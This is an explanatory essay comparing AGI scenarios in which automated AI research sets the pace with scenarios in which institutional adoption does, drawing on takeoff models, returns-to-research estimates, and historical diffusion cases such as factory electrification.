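# What sets the pace in AGI scenarios: an intelligence explosion or institutional adoption

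## What makes events move in an AGI scenario

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as a human. Governments, AI companies and research institutes write scenarios of how the years around its arrival might go, with dates, decisions and crises. These scenarios differ enormously in speed. In some, the world is barely recognisable two years after the first AGI, while in others armies and ministries are still rewriting their purchasing rules a decade later. Much of the difference comes from an often unstated assumption about which process everything else has to wait for. Writers on AI safety tend to assume it is AI research, once AI systems carry it out, and writers on national security tend to assume it is the adoption of new AI by armed forces, agencies and companies.

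### Scenarios, forecasts and drivers

A scenario describes one course that events could take and what it would demand of the people involved, whereas a forecast attaches a date or a probability to an event. The scenario method grew out of systems analysis at RAND, the American research organisation, just after the Second World War. According to *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (2008), its developers wanted a way round the limits of probability in decision making, and Herman Kahn, whom most people credit with the idea, used it to think through how a nuclear war might begin. Nuclear war had no track record from which anyone could compute odds, and AGI has none either.

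*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for British officials by the UK Government Office for Science, makes the same distinction. It explains that forecasting models project past trends forward on a fixed view of how the system works, so they become less reliable as the system changes. It describes scenarios as "not plans or predictions of the future". *Defining scenario* (2018), a review of how the planning literature uses the word, adds that scenarios come in sets, as meaningful alternatives to one another. An AGI scenario that circulates without its alternatives is soon mistaken for a forecast.

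Planners can use a scenario without agreeing on how likely it is. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares AGI with a crisis over Taiwan, which needs comprehensive plans even if officials think it is unlikely.

Every scenario rests on assumptions about what drives events. EFRAG, the European body that drafts corporate reporting standards, defines a scenario as depending on consistent assumptions about "key driving forces", such as the rate of technological change. GO-Science defines a driver as any current or emerging trend likely to shape the field in question. Arguments about AGI need a narrower definition, in which a scenario's driver is the process that sets the pace and order of its events. A reader can identify the driver by imagining each process slowed down and checking whether the other events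 would be delayed too.

### The vocabulary of invention and diffusion

Definitions of AGI vary, which changes forecast dates. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the threshold at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Both dates are now stale, but the 69-year gap shows how much the wording of a question can change the answer.

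Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Genewein and colleagues define it more strictly, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years.

AI systems improve through more compute and better software. Compute is the computing power of the chips and data centres on which developers train and run their models. Software progress covers better algorithms, data and code, which get more out of the same chips. Genewein and colleagues roughly estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms need about a third as much compute as the year before to reach a given performance. Together, these factors multiply to a little over eleven, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective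 compute".

New chips depend on factories and construction projects that take years, whereas a laboratory can use an improved model in the next round of research almost at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on software. It defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, and calls the explosion software-driven if better software produces it without additional hardware.

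All of this concerns invention. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its inventors into wide and effective use, and institutional adoption is diffusion inside organisations, through budgets, rules, training and reorganisation. Sarma and colleagues divide the path from a new capability to its wider effects into stages. The capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Organisations then build it into products and routines. Later, it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or the balance of power. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

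### One story, told twice

Suppose that on 1 January 2028 a laboratory finishes a model that can do all the work of the laboratory's research staff. The laboratory's home country has a large army and a wary rival. The people and events that follow are invented, but some of the intervals between events come from published work.

In the research-driven scenario, the laboratory has the model improve its own software. Chan and colleagues have calculated how this might go if AI systems did all the research and neither compute nor data held them back. In their calculation, software quality doubles in the first four and a half months, and each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. On that schedule, the first doubling comes in mid-May 2028 and the fourth in mid-January 2029. The next five take less than five months in total, and by early June 2029 progress is more than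 ten times as fast as at the start.

Perhaps a few dozen people matter in this version. The research director decides whether to let the run continue, and the head of security has to prevent the model from being stolen. The others include a handful of officials who learn what is happening and whichever foreign intelligence service finds out. In June 2029, the defence ministry is still drafting its first formal request for the January 2028 model, which is by then nine doublings out of date. Even if the ministry scrapped all its purchasing rules, the plot would hardly change.

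Suppose instead that the same model appears on the same day, but adoption sets the pace. AI research speeds up somewhat and then levels off, because experiments have to wait for scarce chips and a large training run can still take three months or more. By the end of 2028 the rival has a slightly weaker model. The ministry writes its request that year, gets money in the 2030 budget, finishes security testing in 2031 and gives the system to its logistics officers in 2032. At first they use it to write the same reports faster. The army doesn't change how it supplies its units until 2035, after a new chief of staff has abolished two layers of headquarters and retrained the remaining officers. The rival made the same changes in 2031, so it holds the advantage for four years despite having the weaker model.

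In this scenario, the pace of events depends mainly on a budget committee, the officials who certify software, and a general willing to close headquarters. A laboratory breakthrough in 2033 would change little, because the home army still hasn't integrated the AI model from 2028.

Seven years from invention to effect may even be quick. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The same lag, counted from 2028, would put the effects of AGI between 2048 and 2068. But Sarma and colleagues also warn against applying this lag to AGI. Cloud services can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help organise its own deployment.

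Published scenarios and essays tend to favour one explanation or the other. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, presents automated research as the main driver, while "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor from the same month, argues that slow adoption sets the pace. The two processes can also run at different speeds in the same world. Sarma and colleagues treat "takeoff", the speed at which capabilities improve, and diffusion as separate disputes. If takeoff were fast and diffusion slow, a few laboratories would have superhuman systems while the rest of the economy looked much as before, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing.

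### The bottleneck rule

Both accounts depend on Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a machine. If one part of a 100-day process takes 90 days, cutting that part to zero makes the whole process ten times faster. Any further speedup has to come from the remaining ten days.

In general, if a share $f$ of the original time becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays as it was, the overall speed-up is

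$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

and however large $s$ grows, $S$ cannot exceed $1/(1-f)$. With $f$ at nine tenths the ceiling is ten. A tenfold acceleration of those nine tenths, which sounds like plenty, yields a speed-up of only about 5.3. Small shares give dismal results. In an illustration from chip design, *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) supposes that writing the design takes a fifth of a project. A tool that writes it twenty times faster then speeds up the project by a factor of 1.235, and an infinitely fast tool would manage 1.25.

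People who expect slow adoption can use this formula to support their case. If ten years pass between an idea and its effective use in an army, and laboratory work accounts for one of them, then instantaneous research still leaves nine years, a speed-up of only about 1.1 times. People who expect an intelligence explosion apply the same formula inside the laboratory, where AI may come to do nearly everything. Raising the automated share of that work from 90 to 99 per cent raises the maximum speed-up from 10 to 100 times, and at full automation this particular limit disappears. They need to show that the unautomated share keeps shrinking. Chan and colleagues list hard-to-automate tasks among the frictions that could stop an explosion, and concede that empirical data on which tasks will resist automation are lacking.

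The formula also assumes that steps follow one another in a fixed order and that the job stays the same. Real work is seldom so strictly serial. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents, mentions that people can also use the extra capacity to do more routine work in the same time, instead of finishing a fixed job sooner. Computer scientists call this Gustafson's law. An army that cannot shorten its approval process might still put many more projects through it at once, if the approving officials can keep up.

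### Sprinters, marathoners and skeptics

Security analysts disagree about what sets the pace. Joseph Webster sorted them into three camps in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, an August 2025 article in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*.

Sprinters believe that AGI is close and that the first country to get it will gain a lasting, perhaps permanent, advantage. If they are right, the United States should build data centres and power supplies as fast as it can, hoard advanced chips and put other long-term military investments second, even if that means giving up a new fighter aircraft or attack submarine. Marathoners expect AI to improve and spread sector by sector. They don't expect AGI by 2030 and think it may never arrive. They believe adoption will decide the contest, so money should go into running existing models cheaply and widely. Skeptics think AGI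 is decades away, if it comes at all, and see similarities to the dot-com bubble. They worry most about overbuilding and would rather buy ships and missiles.

Webster recommends the marathoners' policy for now, mainly because a government can scale it up or down as evidence comes in. That argument holds up better than his other premise, that AGI was unlikely in the near term. A year later, Chan and colleagues urged governments to take seriously the possibility that AI research could be fully automated within a few years. But a government can only scale up in time if the warning comes early enough.

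The camps are useful shorthand, but each combines a view about when AGI will arrive with a view about what happens next. A sprinter need not believe in an intelligence explosion, because larger training runs could produce AGI before 2030 and progress could still be gradual afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor are also hard to place. Webster classes them as skeptics, who doubt that AGI is near. Sarma and colleagues cite them for the position of "economic skeptics", who may accept rapid technical progress and doubt only that it will transform the economy quickly. On that reading, they have more in common with the marathoners.

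The camps do not follow professional lines either. Webster counts most experts in China and the United States as marathoners, but he places Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, among the sprinters. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) writes that AI beyond human cognitive ability should arrive within a decade and bring "immediate and total disruption" to strategic thought. At RAND, Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, describe a research programme that treats AI able to replace or exceed humans as a technically credible possibility, and RAND runs exercises in which officials face a sudden AI crisis. Contributors to a single RAND volume, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), have quite different expectations. Miles Brundage forecasts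 AI capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027 and fears the speed of the race, while James Fearon doubts that even a massive lead in AGI would make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival.

AI specialists are also divided. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists. DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* allows that AGI may turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than the internet's and slow enough for societies to adapt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters put the chance that AI progress would compress six years of advances into two at 18 per cent, even if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Chan's co-authors, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, grant that generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology, because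 experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time.

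## The case that AI research speeds itself up

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human would also be better than any human at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, which could then design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and he called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

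Good's argument leaves out how hard each improvement is to find. If each new design is three times as hard to find as the last, but the designer is only twice as productive, the process slows down. Dating the events of a scenario this way requires numbers for both difficulty and productivity, which researchers have only recently begun to estimate.

### The loop

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then produces still better systems. The workforce grows because each generation of AI can do more of the work, faster and to a higher standard. Older technologies had loops too. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design software, but human engineers still did much of the designing, so faster tools sped up only part of the job. In AI research, machines could take on a growing share of the work until they do all of it.

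AI could supply a research workforce far larger than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has the chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

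That estimate assumes that a system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, but this may not be true at first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a first system that needs thousands of seconds of "thinking" to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. That figure would rise quickly as the system became cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues estimate that even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply an automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

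Since better chips need new factories, people who make the case today hold the stock of hardware fixed and ask whether software alone could keep the loop going. A company that halves the computing power its models need can run twice as many automated researchers on the chips it already owns. In practice companies would keep buying chips, so assuming fixed hardware makes the case harder to prove. Eth and Davidson point out that a software-driven explosion would be a problem for governments, because most proposals for regulating AI track computing hardware, and the explosion could happen without any change in the amount of hardware.

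AI research is also a plausible candidate for early automation. The work happens on computers, many of its results are easy to score, and the companies building AI systems know this job better than any other job. They don't need robots or a biology laboratory to automate it, and they have a strong commercial incentive to try.

### Why some loops explode and others fizzle

Eth and Davidson illustrate the mathematics with a toy model. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the ideas in two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. So after two months, the same chips can run two researchers.

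Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen. If the requirement keeps tripling, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps growing. Now suppose the next doubling takes only three papers, and the requirement rises by half each time. Two researchers finish the three papers in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the number of papers required.

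Economists summarise this contest in one number, the returns to research effort, or $r$. It measures how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the work ever done in the field, doubles once. One doubling of efficiency therefore requires $1/r$ doublings of cumulative effort, which means multiplying it by $2^{1/r}$. Each new doubling also takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the previous one. After full automation, however, the workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the time needed changes by a factor of

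$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

where $T_n$ is the length of the $n$th doubling. If $r$ is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. If $r$ is 1.5, each takes 0.79 times as long as the last and progress accelerates. If $r$ is 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long and progress fades.

If the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months, a figure chosen purely for illustration, and $r$ stays at 1.5, the next three doublings take about 3.2, 2.5 and 2 months, and the tenth takes two weeks. All ten take about seventeen and a half months in total. By then, software is about a thousand times as efficient as at the start and is improving ten times as fast. With $r$ at 0.7, only three doublings would be completed in the same period.

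The formula cannot hold forever. If it did, the doubling time in the first case would shrink towards zero, and efficiency would become infinite after about nineteen and a half months. Hardware has a maximum speed and some problems have to be solved in order, so $r$ must fall below 1 at some point. How much software can improve before then is among the least certain quantities in the argument.

A fizzle could still begin with rapid progress. Eth and Davidson calculate that if full automation cut the first doubling time to one month, an $r$ of 0.7 would allow a roughly thirtyfold improvement in a little under a year.

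The formula also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. The gain is usually smaller, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. Let $\lambda$ (lambda) describe this effect, so that doubling the workforce multiplies the pace by $2^\lambda$. Each doubling time is then $2^{\lambda(1/r-1)}$ times the previous one. Whether progress accelerates still depends only on $r$, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on $\lambda$.

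Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster in 17 months, using a $\lambda$ of 1.40, which means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace. That fits poorly with their warning that extra researchers may duplicate each other's efforts. Davidson and Houlden's simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) sets $\lambda$ at 0.6. If Chan and colleagues' calculation used that value, with $r$ and the first doubling unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years. That would still be an intelligence explosion, but it would leave enough time for a defence ministry to go through a few annual budgets.

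### Estimating the returns

Nobody can yet measure $r$ in a fully automated laboratory, so researchers estimate it from historical data by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of people working on it.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how many tests they run and how much each change improves the program. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses these records to estimate an $r$ of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is just under the threshold of 1. In four other areas of software, including computer vision, the median estimates were above 1, but each relied on a single average growth rate and none was statistically distinguishable from 1. Estimates of $r$ for the American economy as a whole are only about 0.3, so the returns to research effort do seem unusually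 high in software.

Chan and colleagues rely on newer figures from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Its central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes values below 1, which would mean a fizzle. Ho and Whitfill consider the existing data weak and the models badly specified, which is why they call for experiments.

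The estimates of $r$ could be too high or too low. Computing power grew very fast over the years they cover, and some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on bigger computers. If so, $r$ would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, such as teaching it to use tools, and including them would raise $r$.

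Davidson and Houlden try to correct for such problems one at a time. They start with an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and double it, because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They then raise it to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. Next they lower it to 3 because the stock of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because the easiest ideas will be gone by 2030. The final number is close to the original only because several large guesses happen to cancel out. Values above 1 look somewhat more likely than values below 1, but the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

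### The other frictions

Chan and colleagues list four frictions, including diminishing returns and the supply of computing power and data. The most disputed question is whether experiments need ever more computing power, and they call the evidence mixed. The internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers increasingly let models learn from their own attempts at problems where a computer can check the answer, mostly in mathematics and programming. This method suits AI research, where an experiment quickly shows whether a change worked, much better than it suits biology. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce systems that are superhuman at improving AI well before they are superhuman at medicine.

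A third friction is that some tasks are hard to automate. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which fast enough automation can overcome such bottlenecks, but the model includes progress in hardware as well as software, so it supports a software-only explosion only indirectly.

The last friction is training time. A large training run can take three months, but by the tenth doubling in the example above, a new generation of software arrives every two weeks. Laboratories could keep improving one model instead of training a new one from scratch, or use their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Nobody has direct evidence of how much these changes would help.

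### The model behind AI 2027

A scenario needs events as well as growth rates, so *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written for *AI 2027*, divides the path to superintelligence into four milestones. It assumes that a laboratory reaches the first in March 2027 and that computing power for training does not grow after that.

The first milestone is a superhuman coder, which does the programming in AI research as well as the best human programmer, but much faster and in many copies. People still decide which experiments to run. A superhuman AI researcher takes over those decisions too. The next milestone is a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice as large as the gap between that researcher and the median colleague. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals in every cognitive task.

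For each milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a progress multiplier, which is how much faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. A multiplier of 5 means a laboratory makes five weeks of progress in one. They also estimated how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI help.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Years to the next milestone with humans alone (80% interval) | Simulated years to the next milestone |
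|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

The last column follows from the other two. Nineteen years of human work would take about nine months at 25 times the speed and four weeks at 250 times. Because the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during this gap, the simulated time is a little under four months. The next 95 years of human work take two months in the simulation. People working without AI would need more than a century to cross all three gaps, while the simulated times add up to about nine months. The median time to cross all three is thirteen months because some of the simulated paths are extremely slow.

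These results depend on guesses. To get the multiplier of 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding becomes about a hundred times faster, then estimated how much of that gain remains when researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish. They tried three methods for the multiplier of 25. Adding up separate sources of speed gave 417, which they thought too high, while two methods that drew on surveys gave 26 and 24. The surveys were small and informal. One collected eight answers from friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about how much faster research would go if everyone there were as good as the best. The jump from 25 to 250 comes from the same survey. The median answer implied that choosing experiments better would by itself make research 3.25 times faster, and two improvements of that size would make it about ten times faster.

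The human-only times are just as fragile. The 19 years come from assuming that the field had ten years of research behind it when AI matched the median researcher, and that five more years of human work would produce the superhuman researcher. Total effort would then have grown by half, from ten years to fifteen. The next milestone is twice as far away, so effort must grow by half twice more, to almost 34 years, which is 19 more than the first fifteen. If the first step took ten years instead of five, the same method would give 60 years instead of 19.

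Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80 per cent interval for the arrival of superintelligence that runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they considered unavoidable because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from, and they published a new model the same month. The professional forecasters they consulted expected slower progress, with the first gap taking about half a year instead of 0.3 years and the second taking a year. The scenario itself follows one path, in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027, so readers can easily miss how wide the intervals are.

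Kokotajlo and Lifland also have a reply to Amdahl's law. If running experiments takes half of all research time and AI does nothing to shorten it, the speed-up seems limited to a factor of two. But if the AI chooses experiments that are three times as informative, the laboratory learns three times as much in the same period. This reply is sound because research is not a fixed amount of work, but its force depends on how much better than the best people a machine can be at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe there is huge scope for improvement, and their evidence is mainly the gap between good and excellent human researchers.

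### How much progress fits into a year

Davidson and Houlden instead imagine a company that replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies its research labour by 900, but not its supply of chips for experiments. Drawing partly on the same surveys as *AI 2027*, they estimate that software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

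After this jump, the feedback loop begins. They let $r$ range from 0.4 to 3.6 and assume it declines as software approaches the limit of what any algorithm could achieve on the available chips. They put that limit 6 to 16 tenfold improvements away, based partly on how much more efficiently a machine could learn than a human brain. They say this estimate is their shakiest input. The simulation then draws many combinations of values at random and counts the outcomes.

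In about 60 per cent of the runs, more than three years of AI progress happen in less than one year, and in about 20 per cent, more than ten years do. A year of progress here means a year of overall progress at the recent pace, about half of which came from software. For software alone to produce three years of overall progress in one year, it would therefore have to improve six times as fast as before. Ten years of progress in one would require it to improve twenty times as fast.

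The smaller result, four years of overall progress in one, hardly requires an explosion. The company would achieve it if software progress became eight times faster on the first day and stayed there, so feedback only has to be strong enough to keep the pace from falling. Ten years in one is a much stronger claim, because it requires either a very large first jump or a loop that keeps accelerating for some time. At the median values, $r$ is 1.2 and additional labour yields so little that the second doubling takes about 97 per cent as long as the first. In that case, most of the speed-up comes from the sudden arrival of a huge workforce, and comparatively little comes from Good's chain of ever better designers.

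The sudden jump may be exaggerated. Weaker systems will already have sped up research before full automation and found some of the easy improvements. Davidson and Houlden ran one version with a gradual build-up and another in which laboratories had to keep retraining their models, and the broad conclusion held in both. Every version assumes that people never stop the process to understand it, test its safety or get legal advice.

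By a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden give about a 20 per cent chance to an explosion faster than the median case in *Takeoff Forecast*. *AI 2027* is therefore an aggressive scenario by the standards of people who share its basic argument, but not an absurd one. The published estimates are also less independent than their number suggests, because Davidson and Eth are both among Chan's co-authors and *Takeoff Forecast* borrows its treatment of diminishing returns from Davidson's earlier work.

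### The version for security readers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, brought the argument to people concerned with national security in his book-length *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he compares AGI to the atomic bomb and superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which came seven years later and was a thousand times as powerful.

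Aschenbrenner expects the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers, soon working at many times human speed, to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. This requires only a tenfold speed-up from a millionfold increase in researchers. He thinks limited computing power is the most important bottleneck, but he considers the tenfold figure conservative because some human researchers already achieve ten times as much as others with the same chips. His figures also imply that $r$ is about 2, since algorithms became about a hundred times more efficient in four years while the research staff of a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. Even if $r$ were below 1, he argues, so large an increase in labour would still produce a huge one-off advance.

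His timetable is more gradual than his slogans suggest. He expects AI to make research 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026 or 2027, at least three times faster a year later, when it does more than 90% of the work, and ten times faster in 2028 or 2029. In *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), written for the national-security publication *Lawfare*, Trent Kannegieter answered that the case for AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need closer scrutiny. That objection concerns the starting date, and the same loop could begin in 2035 if AGI came then.

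The next step matters more to a defence ministry. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps first by disabling an enemy's forces through hacking and later through entirely new weapons. He compares an army without it to a nineteenth-century brigade with horses and bayonets facing a modern force. He says far less about how laboratories would turn designs into weapons than about how they would speed up research. In a later chapter, *The Project*, he predicts that the American government will have some form of its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his account, the state influences events by taking part in the research, and how quickly its armed forces normally buy and absorb equipment has little effect on the outcome.

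## The case that adoption sets the pace

In Aschenbrenner's story, a superintelligence's design quickly becomes a working weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, suggest that getting from the design to the weapon would take most of the time. They still consider AI a major technology, comparable to electricity.

In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Some readers had misread the word "normal" as a forecast that AI will stall. In their view, neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their position. The position therefore doesn't depend on the weekly news about AI, but it is also hard to test.

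### Four stages and their speed limits

Theories of innovation usually divide it into invention, product development, and diffusion. In a slide deck also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into two stages, because individuals can learn to use a tool long before their employers reorganise around it.

| Stage | Narayanan's example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
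|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding among researchers |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Reliability and the "last mile" of development |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

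Herding means researchers crowd around the same few ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect AI researchers may be worse than other scientists at finding new paradigms. If so, a much larger workforce would help less than its size suggests.

At the product stage, the problem is that a model can be capable of a task but unreliable at it. Language models can pass the bar exam, but legal practice involves different work, and a lawyer who files an invented citation can face serious consequences. Users then need time to learn what a product can do. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, almost a year after their release. Use rose sharply only when OpenAI made ChatGPT switch to them automatically.

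The last stage can take the longest because it requires many people to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are widely recognized.

Narayanan argues that adoption also limits invention, so a laboratory can't simply race ahead and leave its customers to catch up. Developers have largely used up what models can learn from the internet, he says, so AI now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. A laboratory can't learn from work in hospitals that don't yet use its system. This argument directly challenges the research-driven account, but it is weakest for AI research, on which that account depends. AI research takes place on the laboratory's own computers, where results come back quickly. Slow feedback from hospitals could hold back medical AI without stopping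 the laboratory from using AI to improve AI.

### What the factories had to change

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from it to the machines. The position of the shaft determined the layout of the building. At first, many owners who bought electric motors used a large one to turn the same shaft, and gained little.

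The larger gains came once owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in a new single-storey building, and change how they trained and supervised the operators. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

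AI needs no new power lines inside the factory, so the analogy with electrification applies only to reorganisation. A firm that uses a chatbot to write the same reports for the same committees is in much the same position as a factory owner who attached an electric motor to the old shaft.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. A model might design an excellent drug, but a laboratory would still have to make it, patients would have to try it and a regulator would have to approve it. Many of the limits on AI therefore lie outside the system, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should. For this reason they say little about self-improvement, which would improve an AI's software but not shorten the wait for regulatory approval.

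Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence brings a large advantage in most work. Machines win at chess through sheer computation, but they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability includes the tools people use, and that unforeseeable events soon limit forecasting. Their answer is reasonable for elections, but it doesn't apply as easily to engineering or software, where a better design can keep producing benefits.

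In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that projections now show the profession growing for decades, and that nobody has identified an ability that explains this. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026 provides similar evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but its predictions about society mostly wrong, and they say he has conceded this.

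### Ding's theory of rising powers

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applies similar reasoning to competition between states. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which he discussed on the Good Authority podcast episode *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he argues that leadership depends less on making breakthroughs than on spreading them widely. His theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses across the economy and prompt further inventions in the industries that adopt them. Ding thinks the country where the most industries use such a technology gains more than the country that dominates the newest industries, though the gains come later. An older theory holds that a country rises through that early dominance, by collecting the profits while its lead lasts.

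His case from the years between 1870 and 1914 shows the difference. Germany led invention in the science-based industries of the time, and just before the First World War its firms made nearly 90 per cent of the world's synthetic dyes. But the United States overtook Britain first. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that American output per person rose from about 77 per cent of the British level in 1870 to 108 per cent in 1913, while Germany's rose from 58 to 74 per cent.

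Ding attributes much of America's rise to machine tools and interchangeable parts. Methods that began in gun-making spread to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Electricity came too late to explain that rise, since it still drove only a minority of factory machinery in 1913.

A handful of brilliant people can make an invention, but spreading it takes many engineers, because every firm that adopts it needs somebody who can fit it to its own products. American science was not the world's best, and ambitious American chemists went to Germany to study, but the United States trained mechanical engineers in large numbers. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave the states land to fund colleges that taught agriculture and the "mechanic arts", and engineers' societies spread common standards from one industry to the next. Ding calls such institutions skill infrastructure. Under his theory, the number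 of ordinary engineers who can make a model work in a hospital or a shipyard would matter more for AI than the few hundred who can design one.

The American case cannot prove all this, because the United States also had abundant resources, mass immigration and a huge domestic market, which makes it hard to say how much of its rise came from engineers. The theory was also built on technologies that needed human engineers to spread. And it describes a contest that lasted four decades, so it offers little guidance on a rival who gains a decisive lead in two years.

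### How far firms have got

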